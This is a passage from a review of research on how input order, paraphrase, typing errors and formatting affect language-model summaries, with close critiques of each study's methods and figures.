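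Two studies of other tasks looked more closely at individual inputs. *Stable-RAG* (2026) tested how Qwen3 models answer questions from retrieved documents. It kept the document with the answer in a fixed position, reordered the documents around it and counted how often this led to a false answer. The reordering affected models of every size, but the effect was weaker in larger models and when the document with the answer came early.

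*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tested eight random orders of each input with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. For a very high proportion of inputs, the model succeeded with some orders and failed with others. This supports comparing versions of the same input, as in the film experiment. However, answering a question with one correct answer is quite different from writing a summary that has to represent many documents.

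Published reordering tests on clinical notes seem to be scarce. They would also be harder to interpret, because the notes from a hospital stay depend on one another. *Harmonising the Clinical Melody* (2024), a study on summarizing hospital stays, joined the notes in chronological order from admission to discharge. If a doctor stops a drug on the third day because of a reaction on the second, reversing the notes can make it seem that the patient received the drug after the doctor decided to stop it. A fair test would have to keep dates on the notes and check that the summarizer could use them.

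### Summaries of several videos

The most extensive recent test of order in summarization used videos. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested nine multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Each model received frames from two or four short videos and wrote a separate summary of each video. This differs from writing one joint summary, but the video's position in the input should still not affect the quality of its summary.

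The researchers used 708 videos of cooking, household activities, leisure and news. They rotated each group so that every video appeared once in every position, so four videos would be shown in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. For most topics, GPT-5.1 judged what share of the sentences in a human-written description each summary covered. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three human annotators, just below the lowest correlation between any two annotators (0.72). For news, the researchers counted matching stretches of words instead.

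If C₁ to C₄ are the average coverage scores in the four positions, the middle-edge gap is:

gap = (C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2

For Qwen3-VL-8B on short household videos, the coverage scores were 43.9, 41.2, 40.5 and 42.9 percent, which gives a gap of about −2.6 points. The study reports six such gaps for each model, covering different topics and video lengths. Averaging them gives:

| Model | Average gap, in points | Negative gaps out of six |
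|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.1 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −1.7 | 5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −1.6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.1 | 5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | 2 |

Most of the open models covered the middle videos slightly less well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no consistent weakness there. MiMo's figures are less reliable because it often returned the empty template instead of a summary, which counted as zero coverage.

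These effects are small enough that noise is a serious concern. Each setting contained only 27 groups of videos, the models ran at a temperature of 0.9, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs on unchanged input. They print two sets of results for MiniCPM-o-4.5, apparently from the same configuration. The gap for cooking videos is −0.51 points in one and −2.03 in the other. If these came from separate runs, chance alone can shift a gap by more than the size of most averages in the table.

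Another weakness of rotation is that it keeps most neighbours together. In the example above, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. To check whether this mattered, the researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on all 24 orders of the short videos. Its average gap shrank from −1.10 to −0.41 points, and its gap for household videos from −2.57 to −0.49. The researchers still consider rotation a useful approximation. That may be true of the overall pattern, but more than half of this model's apparent weakness in the middle disappeared in the fuller test.

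Whether models covered the earlier or later video better also varied. With two short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first better and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, both by a wide margin. With longer household videos, the difference nearly disappeared for both models. GPT-5.4's weaker summaries were often vague. One described workers near a plaster machine, while the human description was of men making plaster.

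When the researchers asked one model for six sentences per video instead of four, the gap for longer household videos widened from −2.45 to −4.22 points. Telling models to give every video equal attention did not reliably help. In another test, InternVL3.5-14B received all the videos but was asked to summarize only one per request. Coverage in its weakest position rose by 2.9 points with four videos and fell by 4.1 points with two.

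Some summaries also contained details from the wrong video. One video showed a reindeer drinking from a coffee cup, but the summary described the animal with an ice cream cone, which belonged to a boy in another video. The researchers confirmed 96 sentences with such errors when the instructions came after the videos and 52 when they came before. They had searched only for likely cases, so the true numbers may be higher. A text summarizer that made the same mistake might attribute one trial's result to another, and a score for overall similarity could easily fail to reflect the error.

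## Experiments with paraphrase, typing errors and formatting

Reordering leaves each sentence unchanged, but documents also vary in wording, spelling and layout. For example, two news agencies may describe one event in different words, or a summarizer may receive the same report once as a web page and once as plain text. Giorgi and colleagues used back-translation to reword each document more or less evenly, which affected average scores relatively little. Later experiments concentrated the changes on the sentences or words that matter most to a summary, and the effects were larger.

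### Rewording the most relevant sentences

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, reworded only the sentences that a good summary would draw on. Their method has five steps:

1. Take an article and its human-written summary.
2. For each sentence of the summary, find the article sentence that shares the most words with it, giving rare words extra weight.
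3. Have a language model, Llama-2-13B, paraphrase each of these sentences on its own.
4. Put the paraphrases in place of the originals and leave the rest of the article alone.
5. Summarize both versions and compare each result with the human-written summary.

This changes about four of the 33 sentences in a typical CNN/Daily Mail article and one of 19 in an XSum article. The other two collections were Reddit posts and News, a set of 1,000 articles from a project on fake news. The researchers tested four prompted language models and two models trained for summarization, BART and PEGASUS. These are the changes in average scores, as percentages of the original score:

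| Collection and score | Llama-2-13B | GPT-3.5 | Dolly-v2-7B | Mistral-7B | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | −7.4 | −8.8 | −13.8 | −6.8 | −13.0 | −14.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, BERTScore | −0.3 | −0.7 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| XSum, ROUGE-1 | −2.8 | +16.2 | +0.7 | −3.7 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| XSum, BERTScore | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| News, ROUGE-1 | −10.9 | −15.4 | −39.6 | −7.5 | −10.7 | −12.3 |
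| News, BERTScore | −0.1 | −0.7 | −7.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Reddit, ROUGE-1 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −21.9 | −3.0 | −5.4 | −8.8 |
| Reddit, BERTScore | −0.1 | −0.8 | −18.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

ROUGE-1 fell in 22 of 24 cases. ROUGE-2 fell more, by 21 to 32 percent for the four language models on CNN/Daily Mail. Askari and colleagues conclude that large language models "are not consistent summarizers".

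#### Changed words or changed content

The method itself causes some of this drop, because it rewords the sentences that share the most words with the human summary. One article said of some people exposed to Ebola that "none developed the deadly virus", which the paraphrase changed to "none of them contracted the fatal infection". If the human summary used the article's original words, a summary that copied them would match all five. One that copied the paraphrase would match only "none" and "the", and no pair of adjacent words, though it would report the same fact.

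BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms, changed by less than 1 percent for most systems. It usually varies within a narrow range, so a small change can still reflect a real difference, but the pattern suggests that much of the ROUGE loss came from changes in wording. The exception was Dolly, whose BERTScore fell by 19 percent on Reddit. Changes in wording could not easily cause a drop that large, so blank or garbled outputs may have contributed.

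As a control, the researchers paraphrased other sentences, chosen at random, and summarized the articles with Llama-2. ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.6 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 7.1 percent for the relevant sentences in the same sample. This shows that the choice of sentences matters, but not why. The other sentences share fewer words with the human summary, so rewording them would lower ROUGE only slightly even if the summarizer always followed the new wording and never changed the content.

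Askari and colleagues had 22 students rate summaries from XSum and Reddit for faithfulness, coherence and relevance. Across eight combinations of model and collection, the human-written summaries were rated best four times, summaries of the original articles three times and summaries of the paraphrased articles once. But for Llama-2, Dolly and Mistral, paraphrasing changed average relevance by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and sometimes raised it. Only GPT-3.5's relevance score fell clearly, from 4.38 to 3.72 on XSum and from 4.40 to 3.92 on Reddit.

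The GPT-3.5 comparison has a flaw. The researchers collected the model's summaries of the original articles in September 2023 and those of the paraphrased articles in December, and OpenAI updated the model regularly. An update might explain why ROUGE-1 rose by 16 percent on XSum while the students found the summaries less relevant. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero on a tenth of the articles, ROUGE-1 fell by 3.4 percent instead.

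They also had each model summarize the same articles twice. Average scores mostly changed by less than 1 percent, and by at most 3.4 percent for GPT-3.5, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the larger drops. But for the three open models, the two average BERTScores typically agreed to within a millionth of a percent. The repeated summaries were therefore almost certainly identical, perhaps because the software used a fixed random seed. If so, the control shows little about how much those models' summaries vary in ordinary use.

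#### Turning to other sentences

The study's other main finding is that the models seemed to draw on different parts of the article after the paraphrasing. The researchers matched each summary sentence with the most similar article sentence and compared the positions of the matches before and after. The positions shifted for all four language models, though less for Mistral.

Losing a reworded sentence from the summary would matter more than a lower ROUGE score, because readers would lose information. But the matching also relies on shared words. If a summary still says "deadly virus" and the article now says "fatal infection", another sentence that mentions the virus may become the best match, even though the summary hasn't changed. The researchers also added noise by keeping a random selection of sentences when a model wrote too many. Llama-2 wrote the requested number in only 46 percent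 of its summaries of the original articles. At temperature zero, the positions shifted much less than the ROUGE scores did, which Askari and colleagues suggest may be due to the smaller sample.

#### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

The researchers checked the paraphrases against the original sentences with BERTScore, which averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, but several of the examples they print change the facts. A Reddit user wrote that something happened "five years ago (im 18 now)", when they were about 13, but the paraphrase makes them 18 at the time. A dog that was "dirt-covered and emaciated" becomes "badly injured and severely underweight". If a summary of the altered article says that the dog was injured, its score may fall because of the paraphraser's mistake rather than the summarizer's.

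The Reddit example comes from the pairs with the lowest BERTScores, so it isn't typical. But the dog example is one of three that the researchers chose to illustrate the method on CNN/Daily Mail. Without a count of such errors, nobody can tell how much of the measured effect comes from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

### Typing errors and synonyms

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, tested BART and other trained models on misspelt versions of texts from CNN/Daily Mail and Gigaword, a collection of news texts of about 70 words each. In the Gigaword texts, they replaced up to about a third of the words with misspellings people had actually made. ROUGE scores fell substantially for BART and for SSTIA, a system trained on artificially varied examples.

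A single typing error could introduce a false detail into a summary. One text reported that European and Mediterranean ministers had gathered "here" for a conference. BART summarized it correctly, but when "conference" contained a typing error, the summary placed the meeting in Greece, which the text didn't mention.

The researchers also replaced words with near-synonyms. Their software found words that strongly influenced the summary and picked replacements likely to make it worse. The results therefore show a worst case rather than the effect of ordinary differences in word choice between writers. Changing one word per text lowered SSTIA's ROUGE-1 on Gigaword by 4.01 points. On CNN/Daily Mail, changing 5 percent of the words lowered the average ROUGE of R3F, a system designed to be robust, by 7.33 points.

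Three doctoral students rated, from 1 to 5, whether the meaning of 100 original and 100 altered texts was correct. The average fell from 4.4 to 4.1 on Gigaword and to 4.0 on CNN/Daily Mail. These ratings show that the altered texts still made sense, but not that they meant the same as the originals. In one text, "wildfire" became "bonfire", and SSTIA then produced a summary in which winds were pushing a bonfire closer to a California ski resort. The bonfire was in the altered text, so that part was faithful. But the system added California itself, and the resort, Sun Valley, is in Idaho. A drop in ROUGE counts both differences against the summarizer.

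In another text, Barack Obama asked voters to support his government's economic policies. After the researchers changed "government" to "party", BART wrote that he wanted voters to back the policies of the GOP, the opposing party. Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that had become worse and found that the replacement words were on average a quarter as common as the originals. Large language models are trained on far more text, so rare words may affect them less, but this experiment didn't test that.

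#### Newer models

In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) applied metamorphic tests to Google's PaLM, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. They altered texts in ten ways, including replacing words with synonyms and adding random words, and compared each new summary with the summary of the original. A model failed a test if the average similarity of the sentences fell below 0.6. Llama 2 failed 99 percent of the summarization tests, and the other two failed less often.

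Such a high failure rate is probably due as much to the test as to the model. The supposedly meaning-preserving changes include deleting sentences and replacing letters with digits ("apple" becomes "4ppl3"). In one altered text, which the paper gives as a bad example, "Atlan Jayne will leave Qantas tomorrow" has become "Atlhn Jaycezwqil jqave Qnotas aorytou." The researchers took the quality of the altered texts into account when they ranked the kinds of change, but not when they calculated the failure rates. They also gave each model the same inputs 20 times to measure run-to-run variation, but didn't subtract it from the failures.

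A similarity threshold can also miss serious changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a summary can stay similar overall while a name, a number or the conclusion changes. They therefore split the two summaries into segments, match the segments by meaning and look for the pairs that differ most.

They applied this to language models tuned for summarization with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The altered inputs contained typing errors, deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. A training method that penalized the largest differences between segments made the models more robust to all four. The results for deletions are harder to interpret, because a good summary may have to change when text is removed.

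### How many failures are false alarms

Hyun and colleagues didn't check by hand how many of their failures were real. Cho and colleagues did, in their larger study of metamorphic testing. Their catalogue lists 17 metamorphic relations for summarization, but their experiments covered only question answering, sentiment analysis, logical inference between sentences and extracting relations from text. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 failed 18 percent of about 561,000 tests. Only about 60 percent of the failures that the researchers checked by hand were real.

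These rates don't carry over to summarization, but the causes of the false alarms probably do. The most common cause was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a supposed misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Another common cause was errors in the similarity score, which sometimes rated equivalent answers as different. This happened mainly in tasks with free-text answers and never in the inference task, where the models chose among three labels. Summaries are also free text, and longer than these answers, so they may well make the problem worse.

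Repeating the tests is of limited help in telling real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times, and 28 percent failed in all ten runs. Among the hand-checked cases, 21 percent of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. If an altered article contains the word "bonfire", a faithful summary will mention a bonfire in every run. Subtracting run-to-run variation can't remove this error, so a person has to read at least a sample of the altered texts.

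### Headings, lists and line breaks

None of these summarization experiments changed headings, lists or line breaks, so the evidence on layout is mostly indirect. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes software that applies 68 small changes to text, from typing errors to tabs and list markers. To check whether the changes preserved meaning, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare the original and altered versions of a small set of texts. The model rated the meaning as the same in every pair with changed formatting and in 74 percent of pairs with changes to individual words.

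This supports the view that layout is safer to change than wording, but the test was easy. The texts included "What is the capital of France", where layout carries no information. The model's verdicts were also lenient, since it labelled a rewrite of that question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as "same".

Tran also previews tests with multiple-choice science questions. Doubling a space sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Replacing words with commonly confused ones left average accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty answers for each model, so the average again hid changes in individual outputs. These results don't show how often an extra space would alter a summary's content.

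#### When layout is part of the content

In longer documents, layout can carry meaning. *HiStruct+* (2022) describes an extractive summarizer that receives the section titles and each sentence's position in the hierarchy of sections. This information raised its ROUGE scores on scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv. "The effect disappeared in older patients" means something different under "Previous work" than under "Results". If removing the headings changes the summary, the summarizer may have lost information it needed.

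Office documents pose a similar problem. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) describes a system that converts Word files into text for language models. Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, can represent bold and struck-out text but has no standard notation for coloured text, so the system adds its own tags for colours and highlights. If a simpler converter dropped the strikethrough from a clause in a draft contract, a summary could wrongly present the clause as valid while remaining faithful to the text the model received.

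*Less is More* (2026) describes a collection of scientific articles for training summarizers. The collection keeps headings and lists in Markdown, partly because earlier studies had found that language models are sensitive to the format of their input. A model trained on these articles may do worse on plain text, so it would be a good model for testing the effect of layout.

A test of formatting could present each article as plain text, Markdown and HTML. All three versions would need the same heading text, so that only the markup differs. Each version would also have to fit within the model's input limit.

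#### Scanning errors

Software that converts scanned pages into text makes mistakes, such as confusing letters that look alike. Cho and colleagues simulated these errors in their tests, as did *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), which used a language model to grade students' answers. Scanning and typing errors made the grading less accurate. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most, partly because some synonyms changed the answer's meaning, while paraphrasing made little difference.

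That ranking may not hold for summaries. A student's answer may depend on a single word, while a news article usually mentions its main facts more than once. Chen and colleagues likewise thought that longer texts were less vulnerable because the model could rely on other passages. Such repetition doesn't help with a number that appears only once. If a scanner misreads a dose of 15 milligrams as 75, a summarizer that repeats the error is only reporting the text it was given. A fair test of stability would therefore have to use errors that a careful reader could correct from the context.

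## Studies of which parts of the input summaries draw on

In other studies, researchers leave the input unchanged and trace each summary sentence back to the source text it came from. They then plot how often the summaries draw on each part of the input. Several groups have found U-shaped plots, with most matches near the beginning and the end, and concluded that language models neglect the middle. A group that used a different tracing method disputed this in 2025.

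### How researchers trace a summary

Extractive summaries are easy to trace, but for an abstractive summary researchers have to decide which source sentences a new sentence came from. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on an article about the 2015 British election. The article's first sentence reports that three Liberal Democrats lost to the Scottish National Party, and its fourth returns to the Liberal Democrats' defeat in Scotland. The summary reads "High profile Liberal Democrats have lost three strongholds in the Highlands and Islands." Human annotators traced it to those two sentences.

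The oldest method looks for word sequences, usually pairs of adjacent words, that the summary shares with the input. The best match, the ninth sentence, shared only one of the summary's 12 pairs, presumably "Liberal Democrats". In that sentence, someone says the party should hold its head high.

A second method measures how similar two sentences are, for example with BERTScore, which processes them separately before comparing them. It picked four source sentences, but only the article's fourth sentence was correct. The other three were about the same topic but didn't report the loss.

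A cross-encoder is a network that takes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how close they are in meaning, so it can relate "defeat" to "lost three strongholds". It picked only the fourth source sentence, with a score of 0.999. That match was correct, but the method missed the opening sentence, which matters when measuring how much summaries draw on the opening.

To decide how many matches to keep, Rahimi and colleagues rank the source sentences by score and look for the largest drop. They keep the sentences above the drop if their scores also exceed the mean by half a standard deviation. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest drop comes after the second sentence and the threshold is about 0.70, so they would keep the first two sentences.

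They checked the methods against professional annotations of 2,000 pairs of articles and summaries:

| Collection | Method | Precision | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Word pairs | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| XSum | BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| XSum | Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Word pairs | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.07 |

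Precision is the share of a method's matches that the annotators also marked. The position error is the Wasserstein distance between the method's position profile and the annotators', which is the average distance the matches would have to move to turn one profile into the other. If positions run from 0 to 1, as elsewhere in the study, an error of 0.14 is 14 percent of the article's length. The cross-encoder makes the fewest false matches, but BERTScore's position profiles are nearly as accurate, because a false match close to the right sentence changes the profile very little.

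### Early evidence for a U-shape

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, traced the summaries of six language models on ten collections back to the source texts. They first divided each source into 20 equal parts and counted where the summary's word pairs occurred. In eight of the ten collections, the human-written summaries drew more on the beginning of the source. The models' summaries favored the beginning much more strongly, and the distribution of their word pairs across the source differed significantly from that of the human summaries in 51 of 55 comparisons.

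This count included text that the models never received, because many sources were longer than the models' input limits. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the text within the limit. This time, they selected source sentences one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the ROUGE-1 match with the summary, until the match stopped improving. The first and last tenths of the input were now heavily overrepresented among the selected sentences. This U-shape was clear for every model they ran on PubMed papers and on television transcripts.

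When a paper is truncated, the last tenth of the input isn't its conclusion, so importance would not easily explain a preference for it. But the PubMed papers that other researchers sampled averaged only about 3,000 words, short enough to fit within the larger models' limits. For those models, the end of the input was the end of the paper.

Ravaut and colleagues found that summaries tended to score lower when the key material came later in the input. For GPT-3.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the average position of this material was −0.32. Scores that don't use a human summary often showed no such pattern or the opposite one. Articles that make their main point late may also be harder to summarize for other reasons.

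### Measuring bias against human summaries

If the important facts come first, a good summary should draw on the opening. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore define position bias as a departure from the human-written summaries:

position bias = W(P_model, P_human)

P_model and P_human are the shares of sentences in the model's and the human summaries that come from each of ten segments of the articles, and W is the Wasserstein distance. For a simpler example with three segments, suppose the human summaries take 60, 20 and 20 percent of their sentences from the first, second and third segments, and the model's take 80, 10 and 10 percent. To match the human shares, 10 percent of the model's sentences would have to move by one segment and another 10 percent by two, so the bias is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1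 × 2 = 0.3 segments.

The researchers give the example of a story in which a man loses his phone on a kayaking trip and later finds it in the mud. The human summary mentions that he recovers it, while the model's summary stops at the loss. The omission counts as bias because the human summary draws on the end of the story.

Chhabra and colleagues traced summary sentences to the input with the same weighted word matching that Askari and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B had little position bias on CNN/Daily Mail, a second news collection and Reddit posts. Dolly-v2-7B, a smaller model, had a large bias on Reddit. On XSum, which has very short summaries, all the models were biased towards the beginning of the article, while the human summaries seemed to draw evenly on all of it.

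This measure pools all the articles in a collection, so errors can cancel out. If half the articles make their main point at the start and half at the end, a model that always picked the wrong end would have the same profile as the human summaries and a bias of zero.

### Faithfulness to documents in the middle

A summary can cover a document in the middle and still misstate it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, studied this separately from coverage. They matched each summary sentence with the document that supported it best and used only that score. If a summary of five unrelated articles contains one accurate sentence about each, this method rates it fully faithful to all five. Checking every sentence against the third article alone would make the summary seem only 20 percent faithful to that article.

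One study used MiniCheck to score the faithfulness of summaries of six collections. On PubMed, ArXiv (where the "documents" were sections of a paper) and Multi-News, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last. With sets of 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did worse on the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

One weakness is that a sentence combining facts from two documents may not be fully supported by either, so it counts as less faithful even if it is accurate. A bigger concern is the accuracy of the checker, MiniCheck. Compared with human judgments, its balanced accuracy was 84.8 percent on PubMed, 62.3 percent on ArXiv and 56.6 percent on Multi-News, where guessing would give 50. The U-shape is therefore best supported on PubMed, though the accuracy figure for that collection comes from only 40 examples. A separate sentence-matching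 tool produced similar shapes for one of the models, which counts in the study's favour.

#### Faithfulness checks that react to order

Wan and colleagues also tested whether document order affects the checkers. They gave GPT-4o an existing summary and its sources and asked whether the sources supported each sentence. Then they sorted the sources so that the most relevant ones came first, in the middle or last. The summary stayed the same, so GPT-4o's verdict should have stayed the same too. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent:

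| Collection | Original order | Relevant first | Relevant in the middle | Relevant last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| ArXiv | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm (chemistry papers) | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

The news collections are the fairer test, because sorting the sections of a paper disrupts its argument. Accuracy on Multi-News changed by up to 7.8 points, but a handful of changed verdicts could cause that, since the dataset has only 90 annotated summaries. The researchers report no repeated runs to show how often GPT-4o's verdict changed on identical input. More verdicts may also have changed than these differences suggest, because accuracy is an average and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

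The researchers recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, which makes document order irrelevant. This lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy across eight collections by only 0.8 points. They also measured faithfulness by position this way, so the U-shape in those results can't be due to a checker's sensitivity to document order.

### Meetings, chats and phone calls

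Conversations don't put the most important information first, as news articles often do, so a summarizer's preference for the opening is harder to justify. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) collected 2,273 English conversations, from city council meetings to Twitter exchanges, and 500 French calls to the Paris transport authority, and tested ten small open models and GPT-4o.

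Their method identifies the conversation sentences that a summary skips. It compares the vector of each conversation sentence with those of the summary sentences and counts the conversation sentence as skipped if its best match is unusually weak. The summary has a leading bias if most of the skipped sentences come late in the conversation, and a recency bias if most come early.

In short English conversations, all ten open models showed a leading bias (favoring the start) more often than a recency bias (favoring the end). GPT-4o showed a leading bias 61 percent of the time and a recency bias 29 percent of the time, and was otherwise neutral. In French conversations, nine of the ten open models slightly favored the end. This difference may not be due to language, because the French collection contains only service calls, in which callers often get their answer near the end.

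The study also reports that bias nearly disappears in long conversations, where its magnitude falls from about 1.4 to 0.03. Much of this drop comes from the formula. The leading score is:

B = (1/k) · Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

Here k is the number of skipped sentences, rᵢ depends on their positions, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The sum is therefore already an average, and dividing it by k makes the score shrink as conversations get longer. With 50 skipped sentences, the score would be about 1/25 of its value with two, even if the bias were equally strong. The recency score has the same form, and the magnitude is the difference between the two scores, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with length.

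The study's controls confirm the problem. Artificial summaries that copied the first 35 percent of each conversation had a magnitude of 1.55 for short conversations and 0.09 for long ones. In short conversations, random sentences from the middle had a higher magnitude (1.86 to 1.96) than sentences from the opening. The direction of the bias is more reliable, since the method correctly identified the 35 percent copies as leading in about 80 percent of cases.

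Sun and colleagues also advise caution about the long conversations because the models may have covered too little of them to reveal any preference. The benchmark can't show whether models neglect the middle, either. It subtracts the recency score from the leading score, so a summary that used both ends and skipped the middle would look almost neutral.

### The case against neglect of the middle

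Rahimi and colleagues applied their cross-encoder to summaries from five models, including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B. On short texts, they found no U-shape. Human and machine summaries both drew most on the beginning, but the machine summaries drew more on later material than the human ones did. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average position of the material used, on a scale from 0 (start) to 1 (end), was 0.32 for the human summaries and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the models.

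The researchers describe this as a more balanced use of the text. Under Chhabra and colleagues' definition, it would be position bias, because the models differ from human summarizers in which parts of the text they draw on. Whether it improves the summaries depends on how important the later material is, and that can't be judged from position alone.

Their results for long documents support their conclusion less clearly. On ArXiv papers, the models overused the beginning and the end. Mistral-7B took 38 percent of its material from the first of five sections, compared with 27 percent for the human summaries. Three of the five models differed significantly from the human summaries in how much they drew on each section. The other two were Phi-3 and Qwen, for which the study lists identical quality scores on ArXiv, probably because of a copying error. On government reports, most of the models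 drew on the sections in proportions close to the human ones.

As direct evidence that the models don't neglect the middle, the researchers cite Multi-News, where the median position of the material used in the summaries was close to 0.45 for most models. But a summary that took half its material from the first article and half from the last would also have a median near the middle. The researchers also cite high entropy as a sign that the models used many sources. The average entropy reaches 3.85, but the largest sets have nine articles, which allow at most 3.17 bits, so these values can't measure how evenly the summaries drew on the articles.

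A better argument against strong neglect of the middle is that four of the five models had full profiles very close to those of the human summaries. The prompt may have helped, because it asked for a summary of each article, whereas Ravaut and colleagues had asked only for a summary of the text in a given number of sentences.

### Tracing errors and the location of important content

The studies disagree most clearly about XSum. Both groups that matched words found that the human summaries drew evenly on the article, while the models favoured the beginning. With the cross-encoder, the human summaries favoured the beginning and the models drew on the article more evenly.

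Errors in tracing summaries back to the article can produce this reversal. About 84 percent of the word pairs in XSum's human summaries don't occur in the article, and the few that do are often common phrases that could appear anywhere in it. Suppose a human and a model draw on exactly the same sentences, with an average position of 0.30, and that false matches are spread evenly through the article, averaging 0.50. If half of the human summary's matches are false but only a fifth of the model's are, the measured averages are 0.40 and 0.34. The model then seems to draw more on the opening than the human does, but only because it copied more words and so had a smaller share of false matches.

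The cross-encoder has this problem too, since about a fifth of its matches are false. If it makes more errors on the models' summaries than on the human ones, the models' average will move toward 0.50, the same direction as the shift that Rahimi and colleagues report. On CNN/Daily Mail, the smallest shift (0.32 to 0.36) would appear if an extra 22 percent of the matches were false and evenly spread, but the largest would require more than an extra 50 percent. Errors could explain some of the shift but probably not all of it.

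For short news articles, the cross-encoder results are more convincing than the word counts, and they show no sign that summarizers neglect the middle. For scientific papers, however, ROUGE-1 matching, the faithfulness check by Wan and colleagues, and the cross-encoder all suggest that summarizers use the middle less or treat it less faithfully, so the tracing method is unlikely to be the main cause of this pattern.

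The pattern in papers partly reflects where the important content is. Summaries that drew evenly on five sections would take 20 percent from the first, but the human summaries took 27 percent and Mistral's took 38 percent. By this rough measure, 7 of the 18 percentage points by which Mistral exceeded an even split match the human preference, and the other 11 go beyond it. Mistral was an extreme case, though. The cross-encoder's accuracy on papers is also unknown, because the annotations used to validate it covered only news.

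### Moving the same content

Even a perfectly accurate position profile can't show whether a summarizer is stable when its input is reordered. LexRank's news summaries draw heavily on the opening of the article, although the method ignores position. Conversely, a summarizer could use only the first of two reviews for half of the films and only the second for the other half. Its profile would be even, but swapping the reviews would change every summary.

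Only a test that moves the same content can reveal this. Rahimi and colleagues ran one with pairs of unrelated texts. They asked for the key point of each text, swapped the two and counted how many sentences of a given text the summary drew on. The cross-encoder scores each pair of sentences separately, so the swap can't affect its scores. The number of sentences changed as follows when a text moved from first to second place:

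| Model | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SAMSum (chats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +18% | +18% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −6% | +5% | −24% |
| Mistral-7B | +18% | +19% | +24% |
| Phi-3-mini | +11% | +3% | +15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8% | +5% | +13% |

Thirteen of these 15 differences were statistically significant, and most favoured the second text. Rahimi and colleagues call the effects modest and emphasize that the average position of the selected material within each text rarely changed. But a difference of almost a fifth is substantial when the prompt asks about both texts, and the summaries could have drawn on different sentences even where the average position stayed the same. These results are good evidence of order sensitivity, although Rahimi and colleagues make the strongest argument against position bias.

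Ravaut and colleagues ran a related test in which they placed one relevant document among four or six irrelevant ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and told the models to summarize only the relevant one. They moved this document through every position, and scores dropped noticeably when it was neither first nor last. GPT-3.5's summaries remained coherent but contained less information from the document. Position had a real effect in this test, but picking out one labelled document is different from balancing several relevant ones.

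They also removed the middle documents. On Multi-News, this lowered the models' average performance across five scores by at most 9 percent. They took the limited drop as evidence that the models largely ignore the middle, but overlap between news articles about the same event could explain it just as well. GPT-3.5's score for the facts its summary shared with the human summary fell by 14 percent, so it had made some use of the middle articles.

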